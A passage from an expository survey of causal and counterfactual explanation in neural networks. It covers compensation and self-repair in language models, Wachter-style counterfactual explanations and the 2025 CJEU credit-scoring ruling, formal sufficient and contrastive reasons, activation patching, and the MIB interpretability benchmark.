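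Larger models compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the predicted word. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer contributing more, and some came from later layers that normally lower the top word's score but now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produced it or the ones that would have compensated, and suggest that theories of what causes particular events may help answer this.

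Partial compensation also explains Mueller's puzzling claim that removing components one at a time would reveal the preempting cause and miss only the backup. The claim is false for the network above, where the backup is perfect. But if h2 could supply only 0.7 without h1, removing h1 would lower the output from 1 to 0.7. An experimenter would then find h1 but measure its effect as 0.3, although h1 had supplied the whole output.

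A model can compensate for a removed component without another component taking over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several model families on ordinary text. Compensation was widespread but incomplete, and it varied greatly from word to word. They attribute possibly 30% of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the model's internal values. Removing a head usually makes these values smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

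Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are really counterweights, which oppose the main component even in the intact model. Suppose one unit adds 3 to an output, and another subtracts two-thirds of whatever the first adds, so that the output is 1. Removing the first unit lowers the output by only 1, because the second then subtracts nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how later components responded. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of those 68, 52 were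 counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some of the standard examples of preemption in language models are not preemption. A trace would also be more informative than the h2 example suggests, because a counterweight is already active in the normal run. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads, then held the heads their method had picked out at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. This result fits both accounts, since holding a counterweight at its normal level of opposition would also lower the margin. Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments cover only one true-or-false task, so backups may still exist elsewhere.

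On either account, the result of removing a component depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a finch's song, but finches recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

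### Redundant causes

Mueller also worries about causes that act at the same time. Suppose two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, removing either has little effect, so a search that removes one component at a time may miss both. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both might promote the names of countries. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts might distinguish them.

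Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. But Mueller still objects to missing a few causes, because models may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

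One remedy is to remove components in combination, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Mueller also recommends activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. In the network with h1 and h2, both units and the output are 0 at x = 0. Setting either unit to 1 raises the output to 1, so the experimenter finds both the working cause and the backup.

Mueller considers other theories of causation, including Salmon's, and concludes that counterfactual theories are still the most useful for neural networks if researchers interpret them correctly. In medicine it is often hard to find out what would have happened otherwise, but anyone with full access to a network can run the alternative.

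### Why a chain of causes may not connect its ends

Mueller's other main argument is a problem for anyone who reads a trace as a chain of difference-makers. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Dependence is therefore not transitive. It can hold at every step of a chain without holding between its ends.

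The same thing happens in a two-step calculation in which x can only be 0 or 1:

m = 2x − 1

y = |m|

At x = 1, m is 1 and y is 1. Changing x to 0 changes m to −1, so m depends on x. Setting m to 0 changes y to 0, so y depends on m. But y is 1 for both values of x. The trace "x = 1, m = 1, y = 1" is complete, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that y is 1 because x was 1 rather than 0.

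The chain breaks because the experiment on m uses a value that neither permitted input can produce. Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity: the first variable can produce every possible value of the middle one, and every path from the first to the last passes through the middle one. If x could also take values between the two permitted inputs, x = 0.5 would give m = 0 and y = 0, so the output would depend on x.

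Mueller expects these conditions to fail in most networks. Many neurons jointly determine the activation of each neuron in the next layer, and the number of paths that avoid a given neuron grows rapidly with the distance between layers. The complete set of activations at the end of a layer might be an exception, because all later computation must use it, but such a large unit is hard to interpret.

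Researchers who map circuits must decide whether to include components that affect later components but have little effect on the output. Mueller gives the example of Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. An earlier map of the circuit included a feature for continuing sequences but nothing leading into it, because the method kept only components with a large enough effect on the final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target. The new map showed features for particular numbers leading to features for lists of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences.

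This supports the mechanical view because the new map, unlike the old one, shows how the model builds up the idea of a sequence. But the new map also included features for numbered citations, which may reflect the particular texts in the dataset more than how the model continues sequences. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local steps, using varied data to filter out incidental ones, and reading each link as a claim about the two components it joins.

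### Strevens's removal of irrelevant detail

Strevens's method is a compromise between the two views because it starts from the full causal story, as Salmon would, and then weakens the premises until only the difference-makers remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a breaking window. The full physical story determines exactly how the glass shatters, but most of that detail is unnecessary for explaining only why the window broke. Strevens limits how general the remaining story can become. He rejects "A rock or a sonic boom struck the window", although it would guarantee the breaking, because the two processes are physically too different.

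His method can handle preemption with some care. In the network with h1 and h2 at x = 1, suppose the outcome to explain is that y is at least 1. In the actual run, h1 was 1, h2 was 0 and y was their sum. The outcome no longer follows without the premise that h1 was 1, so h1 made a difference. The premise about h2 can be weakened to "h2 was not negative".

The result changes if the account includes the rule h2 = ReLU(x − h1). The outcome then follows from x = 1 whatever the value of h1, because h2 makes up any shortfall. This makes h1 seem irrelevant. Strevens can respond that the deduction must mirror the causal influences actually at work, and that h2 contributed nothing in this run. But according to the encyclopedia, he leaves the idea of mirroring largely to intuition.

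It is debatable whether Strevens's method already uses counterfactual reasoning. The removal step is a matter of logic and does not involve asking what would have happened without the cause. But the method needs a prior account of causal influence, and Strevens allows that account to be counterfactual.

The premises that remain also cover cases that did not happen. In the loan network, "income exceeds debt by less than 1.5" guarantees refusal only if the network would refuse every applicant who fits that description. Checking this requires the network's rules as well as the trace of one application. Strevens's method therefore requires some knowledge of other possible cases, but only those in which the outcome stays the same. Woodward also requires an explanation to cover cases in which the outcome changes.

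## The view that counterfactual answers need no look inside the model

Many refused applicants want to see an application that would have succeeded. Anyone who can run the network can look for one by trying other applications, and Wachter and colleagues based their proposal on this. They argued that a model's internal logic is hard to explain to a layperson, that companies have reasons to keep it secret, and that the people affected by a decision can manage without it.

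They wanted an explanation to help someone understand a decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would bring a better result in future. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000 that a debt of £15,000 would have led to approval. If the applicant owes only £15,000, the bank's records are wrong and the applicant can contest the refusal. If the records are right, the applicant knows that repaying £5,000 would be enough, provided that the network and everything else stay the same.

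### Searching for the nearest approval

An ideal counterfactual, for Wachter and colleagues, changes the input as little as possible. To find it, they keep the network's weights fixed and search for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's score for the new input, y′ is the target score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the new input and the actual one. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the actual input. λ sets the weight of the first term. In practice, the method is to solve for x′, increase λ and repeat until the score is close enough to the target.

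In the loan network, the applicant's score is 1 and the target is 1.5. For small changes, raising income or cutting debt by a total of t raises the score by t. If the distance is the sum of the two changes, the quantity to minimise is λ(t − 0.5)² + t, and for λ of at least 1 the best t is 0.5 − 1/(2λ). This gives 0 (no change) for λ = 1, 0.45 for λ = 10 and 0.495 for λ = 100. As λ grows, the score approaches 1.5 from below, so a bank would need to set the target slightly above the threshold.

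Wachter and colleagues ran the search with Adam, a standard method for training networks. Adam follows the slope of the score, which a computer normally calculates from the network's weights, so whoever runs the search uses the network's internals even though the applicant does not have to understand them. This kind of search can stop at an input that is the best among similar inputs but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore started from several random points, kept the best result, and suggested offering the others as alternative explanations.

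### What counts as nearest

As well as raising income or cutting debt by 0.5, the applicant could move each by 0.25. Three measures of distance compare these changes differently:

| Change | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Debt down 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income up 0.25, debt down 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2 |

As a first choice for measuring distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the size of each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies across the data, and adding up the results. Suppose the deviation is 2 for income and 1 for debt. Raising income by 0.5 then gives a distance of 0.25, while cutting debt by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, so the nearest approval is the one with the higher income. This way of measuring distance also tends to produce answers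 that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

They tested several measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each student, they asked what would have led to an average prediction. For one student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the answer with squared straight-line distance was an impossible GPA of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9. This measure treats a one-point change in GPA like a one-point change in LSAT score, although GPAs have a much smaller range. With the recommended measure, the GPA stayed the same and the LSAT score fell to 32.4.

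The search also gave race values such as 0.3 until the researchers restricted it to the two codes in the data. After that, the counterfactuals for both Black students in their examples changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

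### The Court of Justice on credit scores

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have such a right when a decision about them is fully automated.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. One Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The second court's expert thought the customer should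 receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value the firm had given her for each factor.

The Court ruled that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a way that lets her understand which data it used. It held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly states that this "could in particular be appropriate".

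Neither wording requires a counterfactual, and the Court's formal answer does not mention changes in the data. The ruling supports Wachter and colleagues' claim that people do not need the full algorithm, but a counterfactual alone may not always satisfy the duty to explain the procedure and principles. For example, an applicant who learns only that a slightly higher income would have been enough does not learn that the bank also used their debt.

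The ruling also counts against the bank that hands over a list of calculations, because the Court objected that such a list is hard to understand. Lipton or Woodward would object that the list doesn't identify what made the difference, which the Court did not consider.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A nearest counterfactual describes one application that would have succeeded. One can also ask which entries on the actual application guaranteed the refusal, and which entries could have reversed it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give the standard definitions:

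- A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision. Every input with the same values for those features gets the same decision, whatever its other values.
- A contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the decision. At least one input that differs from the actual one only in those features gets a different decision.

Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would stop the set from qualifying. The following table applies the definitions to two refused applicants, assuming that income and debt can be any amount from zero up.

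| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Income 3, debt 2 | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| Income 1, debt 3 | {income}, {debt} | {income, debt} |

The first applicant could get the loan by changing either entry, so neither entry alone guarantees the refusal. The second applicant's refusal is overdetermined, because each entry is enough to guarantee it. With an income of 1, the score is only 1 even if the debt is zero. With a debt of 3, the score never exceeds 1, because the second hidden unit starts to lower it once income passes 4. This applicant must change both entries to get the loan, for example to an income of 3 and a debt of 1.

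In both rows, each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If a pair shared none, one could change the decision by altering only the contrastive features. That is impossible, because the sufficient features would keep their original values, and those values guarantee the original decision.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other, so a full answer to "why was I refused?" also determines the full answer to "what could have changed the refusal?"

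A contrastive reason identifies features that could change the decision, but not the values they would need to take. Income is a contrastive reason for the applicant at (3, 2), but raising it to 5 leads to another refusal. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose "conjunctive counterfactuals", which specify the new values and which other features must stay the same. These guarantee the new decision whatever values the remaining features take. If the bank's form also asked for a postcode that the network ignored, "income 4, with debt still at 2" would guarantee approval at every postcode.

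Ignatiev and colleagues computed such explanations for neural networks and for models made of many decision trees. Their explanations generally changed no more features than those from popular methods that return a single new input. They also come closer to the rules Buijsman wants, because each covers a range of cases.

### Why the smallest change is hard to find

Even someone who knows every weight in a model may be unable to find the fewest input features whose change would alter its decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) analyses how hard this task is for different kinds of model and shows that it is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers. One proposed change is quick to check by rerunning the network, but with 100 yes-or-no features, there are more than 79 million ways to change up to five of them. No known method finds the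 answer quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is probably harder still. Even checking a proposed answer is difficult, because it requires showing that no combination of values for the other features would change the decision. Both problems are easy for a perceptron, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

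*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves related results for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs. The problem is NP-complete if the features outside the sufficient reason switch to fixed baseline values, and it moves to a class that is probably harder if the decision must stay the same across a range of values for those features.

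The difficulty remains even with full access to the model. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) formally defines the two problems with the model itself as input to the algorithm. A trace and the weights therefore determine the smallest change, but may not give anyone a practical way to find it.

These results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem), yet modern solvers can often do it. Finding the contrastive examples first and then computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a smallest sufficient reason directly. Wachter and colleagues avoid the problem by using a search that returns a good candidate without proving that nothing nearer exists.

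When inputs can take any value, no number of reruns can prove that a change is the smallest one that would alter the decision. Such a proof requires some knowledge of how the network calculates its score, which limits the claim that counterfactual answers need no look inside the model.

### Prompts and sampled text

A language model produces text instead of a decision, and the same prompt can lead to different texts. Simply running the prompt again might produce the change one was looking for. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt the method by asking how the prompt affects a score calculated from many outputs. Their algorithm works as follows:

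1. Run the prompt several times and use a classifier to rate each output for some characteristic, such as negative sentiment. Combine the ratings into one score, such as an average.
2. If the score is above a chosen threshold, replace one word or sentence of the prompt with underscores and repeat the first step. Do this for each word or sentence in turn.
3. Report each one whose removal brings the score below the threshold. Then try combinations of the others, starting with the smallest.

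In one example, they ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2. The stories were usually negative but sometimes positive, so no word could explain the sentiment of every story. Removing "horrible" made the average sentiment positive, although many stories were still negative. Someone who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have set a different threshold, and might have found a different explanation or none.

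Goethals and colleagues also had two small language models write news stories from headlines, and used a classifier to label the stories left, centre or right. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, both models produced right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced the number to 3 for one model, and masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 for the other. Masking the word "to" also reduced the second model's number to 1, and the method does not show why.

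In ten runs, a masked prompt that really leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time will still fall below the threshold of 5 in 10 by chance about one time in six. To test whether the explanations applied more widely, Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in their explanations for one model and found 100 new headlines containing many of them. These headlines produced right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4%.

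The synonym result is better evidence that the words matter, because swapping in synonyms keeps the subject of each headline roughly the same. But rewording other parts of the headlines might have had a similar effect. A test with long story prompts did compare targeted rewording with random rewording. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified reduced the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the reduction didn't depend on which sentences were reworded.

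### Rival answers and unrealistic inputs

A refusal can have many correct counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which ones to report. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different ones and considering what the person can change. That helps applicants, but it does not settle what kind of answer a counterfactual should be.

Amgoud and Cooper divide their five types into two groups. The first group identifies part of the actual input without which the decision would have been different, and the second gives new values that would change the decision. Nearly all existing methods produce a single type from the second group. The first group can't always replace it because, as one of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility results shows, some decisions have no part for which every possible change would lead to a different decision. The refusal at (3, 2) is an example, since the network would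 still refuse the loan if income changed to 2, debt changed to 3, or both.

A second objection is that the nearest input may be one that would never occur. For an image classifier, finding it is essentially the same as finding an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible change that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Wachter and colleagues accept that such images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. They say counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can describe that range better.

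Even a realistic input may not result from a realistic action. Suppose the applicant at (3, 2) borrows £5,000 for a course that raises their income by £5,000. According to the bank's counterfactual, the network would approve an income of 3.5 if debt stayed at 2. But the new application is (3.5, 2.5), which still scores 1, so the network refuses it again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately assume that features are independent, partly because it is difficult to model accurately how they affect one another. They also point out that this assumption is sensible when someone is checking a record for errors.

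Excluding unrealistic inputs can make explanations harder to compute. Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels is a sufficient reason for "0" only if the label stays the same whatever the other pixels show, even part of a cat. One can exclude such unrealistic images by adding a second model that recognises realistic ones, but finding a sufficient reason then becomes at least as hard as explaining the second model, which may need to be far more complex than the tree. In this example, adding the second model turns an easy task into an NP-hard one.

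### What the nearest change leaves out

A bank could define distance in a way that hides its model's use of race. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, imagines a bank that does this by counting any change of race as larger than any other change. The bank's counterfactuals would all be true, but none would mention race as long as some other change could reverse the decision. An applicant named Alex, who suspects that he was refused because of his race, could not use them to decide whether to contest the refusal.

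Baron tests counterfactual explanations against Woodward's definition of a cause. An input is a cause of the decision if some change to it, however large, would alter the decision while the other inputs stay the same. A group of inputs can also be a cause if changing them together would alter the decision. By this standard, every correct counterfactual gives some causal information, because the inputs it changes are a cause, either singly or together. But a search for the nearest change can miss causes that alter the decision only when they are changed by a larger amount.

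He therefore recommends giving people two lists. The first contains every cause of the decision, whether a single input or several acting together, and helps people understand and contest it. The second contains counterfactuals that they could act on. The first list alone wouldn't guide action well, because some causes may matter only at extreme values, which could mean paying off a $200,000 debt, and people can't change others, such as age.

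The first list needs a stricter definition than Baron gives. He counts an input as part of a cause if it is a cause only in combination with others. Taken literally, this definition includes a postcode that the network ignores, because changing the postcode and income together can reverse a refusal. Requiring that no smaller group of inputs would have been enough to reverse the decision removes the postcode and makes this a list of contrastive reasons. Producing a complete list could still take a lot of computation, and Baron acknowledges that researchers have not yet shown that it is practical.

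A complete list of causes still doesn't explain why a change works. Suppose the loan network refuses an applicant with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £20,000. If distance is the sum of the changes in income and debt, the nearest approval is at an income £7,500 lower. The bank's explanation would be correct, but the applicant could reasonably find it baffling. Running the network at many incomes would show that the score rises until income reaches £40,000 and then falls. An outsider could therefore discover the rule without knowing that a second hidden unit produces it.

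Other facts about a network, such as whether it contains the perfect backup unit described in the previous section, cannot be learned from its responses to inputs. Knowing a large language model's internals may also help people predict its responses to new inputs. Researchers have tested this by comparing readers of a model's internals with readers of its transcripts alone.

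## The view that interventions on internal variables supply the answers

Running the loan network on many applications shows which ones it would approve, but not what each hidden unit contributes to a decision. Researchers in causal interpretability find this out by intervening on the units themselves. Much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability already comes from runs that would not otherwise have taken place, so these researchers can reject the complaint that the field only lists calculations. Mueller and colleagues classify a study as causal if it puts a model's inputs or internals into states they would not naturally have taken. Some mechanistic work does not qualify, such as training sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, on activations recorded without any intervention.

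### Activation patching step by step

The most common intervention is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a contrast prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value. Everything that depends on it then recomputes.
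4. Compare the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run on the original prompt.
5. Repeat for each layer or component of interest.

Each test therefore needs two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts. If the output moves towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

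The contrast prompt works much like Lipton's foil, because changing it changes what the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt helps locate where the model recalls facts about a landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt to find where the model represents the language, and a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" to find what determines which fact it recalls. Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other is about Joe Biden, patching will find components that distinguish the two leaders but miss a component that encodes only that the answer is a country.

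### Patching the loan network

The original input is the refused applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, and the contrast input has an income of 5 and the same debt. The following table shows the result of copying one or both hidden activations from the contrast run into the original run.

| Run | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input (3, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | refusal |
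| Contrast input (5, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | refusal |
| Original with h1 patched | 3 | 0 | 3 | approval |
| Original with h2 patched | 1 | 1 | −2 | refusal |
| Original with both patched | 3 | 1 | 0 | refusal |

Patching h1 alone turns the refusal into an approval, but swapping the whole input still produces a refusal. Both results are correct. Patching h1 tests an internal counterfactual, in which h1 changes and h2 stays at 0. Swapping the input tests an input counterfactual, in which the higher income raises both units and the penalty from h2 cancels the benefit from h1.

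The patched run matches some real applications. An applicant with an income of 3 and no debt has an h1 of 3 and an h2 of 0, as does one with an income of 4 and a debt of 1. The patch took its value from a run with a higher income, but it had the same effect as paying off the applicant's debt.

In a language model, a patch may reproduce only a small part of the effect of changing the prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes an experiment on two reasoning models. Researchers identified two groups of tokens (words or pieces of words) that seemed important to the effect of a change in the prompt, then replaced the activations at these tokens with those from the changed prompt. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% of the change in the output distribution in one model and 19.3% in the other, so most of the effect must have depended on activations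 outside the two groups.

### The two directions of patching

A researcher can copy activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, which they call noising, tests whether the replaced activations are necessary to maintain it.

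The two directions can seem to conflict. The loan network approves an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 (h1 = 2, h2 = 0) but refuses one with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 (h1 = 1, h2 = 1).

| Unit patched | Approved run into refused run | Refused run into approved run |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | score −1, refusal | score 1, refusal |
| h2 | score 1, refusal | score −1, refusal |
| Both | score 2, approval | score −2, refusal |

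Neither unit alone can restore approval, but changing either one destroys it. Someone who tested only whether each unit restores approval might conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an AND gate, because approval needs both a large enough surplus and a low enough penalty. In an OR gate, where either component is enough, denoising reveals both and noising reveals neither. The backup components from the earlier discussion of preemption can behave like an OR gate.

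Restoring a behaviour by patching a component also does not show that the component produces the behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Patching in the neuron's normal output is enough to restore "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head copied. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often call a component "the mechanism" for a behaviour when they have shown only that it is sufficient. They recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity.

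### Why this token rather than that one

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce next, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers can turn "why Rome rather than Paris?" into a measurement by subtracting one logit from the other:

logit("Rome") − logit("Paris")

A component that raises both scores equally, perhaps because it encodes that a city should come next, does not change this difference. A cause shared by the fact and the foil fails Lipton's Difference Condition for the same reason.

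The idea has a history in work on contrastive explanation. In Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, the main illustration is a biography that a classifier labels "dentist". The words that explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "accountant" may differ from those that explain why it is "dentist" rather than "surgeon". Such a classifier turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a separate list of weights for each label. If the weights are w1 for the fact and w2 for the foil, the classifier prefers the fact when

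(w1 − w2) · h > 0

Only the part of h along the direction w1 − w2 affects the choice between these two labels. Jacovi and colleagues kept only that part.

The researchers used this method on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when the first sentence contains all the important words of the second. After they removed information about this overlap, the probability of "follows" as a share of the total for "follows" and "neither" fell by 0.433. As a share of the total for "follows" and "contradicts", it fell by only 0.006. The overlap helped explain why the model chose "follows" over "neither", but hardly explained why it chose "follows" over "contradicts".

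*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended the approach to next-word prediction. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods often attribute this mostly to the last word, "from", which explains only why the next word should end in "-ing". Yin and Neubig instead measured how each input word affected the difference in score between two possible next words. "Dog" raised the score of "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raised it relative to "walking". In tests of grammar, contrastive methods were better than standard ones at finding the word that determined the right choice when GPT-2 made that choice, but neither kind was clearly better when GPT-2 was wrong.

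These early methods mainly credited parts of the input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a newer method that also traces the difference through the model's hidden states to find out why the model preferred a wrong token to a plausible alternative.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures of a patch's effect, partly because it can show small contributions. In the loan network, which has a single score, replacing an h1 of 1 with 3 always raises the score by 2. This changes the decision when h2 is 0 (the score goes from 1 to 3) but not when h2 is 1 (the score goes from −2 to 0). Someone who recorded only decisions would conclude that h1 matters only in the first case.

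The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises if the right answer's score goes up or the wrong answer's score goes down. A patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and so appear to help. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two scores separately.

### Matching a simple causal model to the network

Patching shows that an activation affects the model's output, but not what the activation represents. Researchers use causal abstraction to test hypotheses about what it represents. They write a simple causal model of how the network might perform a task, match each variable in the causal model to a part of the network, and check whether swapping values has the same effect in both.

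*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with addition. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, by carrying a one when the units come to ten or more. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. In this simple model of the network, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's changes the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers then make the corresponding swap in the network by running it on "17+25=" with the features thought to represent the carry set to their values from "30+47=". An answer of 32 is evidence that those features represent the carry. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the simple model and the network agree.

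This test can expose an error that comparing inputs with outputs would miss. Suppose someone describes the loan network with the correct equations but thinks that h1 represents income. The description gives the right decision for every application, but it predicts that copying h1 from (5, 2) into (3, 2) will have the same effect as raising income to 5, which gives a score of 0 and a refusal. The actual result is a score of 3 and an approval, so h1 does not represent income. A description in which h1 represents the surplus of income over debt, with the penalty computed separately, correctly predicts a score of 3.

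### What the MIB benchmark found

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on this test and on how well they find circuits. Its models range from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about Mary and John from the discussion of self-repair.

In the circuit part, each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, patches the rest with values from a contrast input, and measures how much of the model's logit difference survives:

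faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" means every component has been replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit gives the same logit difference as the whole model. The benchmark calculates this value for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and scores each method by how far its results are from 1 on average, so lower scores are better.

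Randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7 on the Mary and John task, while the best methods scored 0.03 or less on all four models. Measuring the exact effect of patching each connection was not always the best method. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on a small Qwen model, where a faster approximation scored 0.01. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The exact method was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

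The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question has options labelled A to D, and the contrast question has options labelled W to Z, with X correct. Copying the position from the contrast question into the original should produce B, the second letter in the original, whereas copying the answer letter should produce X.

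The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains directions in the activations so that swaps along them have the effects the simple model predicts. For the position variable on a set of school science questions, its accuracy in Llama averaged 74% across layers, compared with 69% for selecting individual neurons, 55% for selecting sparse autoencoder features, and 47% for swapping the whole set of activations. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search because only that method could use the hypothesis to construct its features as well as to select them.

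None of the methods found the carry reliably. Their results for one model were no better than chance, and the highest accuracy in any layer of Llama was 65%. The models may not carry ones at all, or they may represent the carry in a form these methods cannot detect. Correct answers therefore do not show that a model adds as people do. The benchmark also leaves out examples the model answers incorrectly, so a high score does not show that the simple model explains mistakes.

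### Are counterfactual claims verifiable?

Joshi and colleagues argue that most of this evidence falls short of answering counterfactual questions. They apply Pearl's ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? If so, one can detect refusal from the activations, but the model might not use them to decide.
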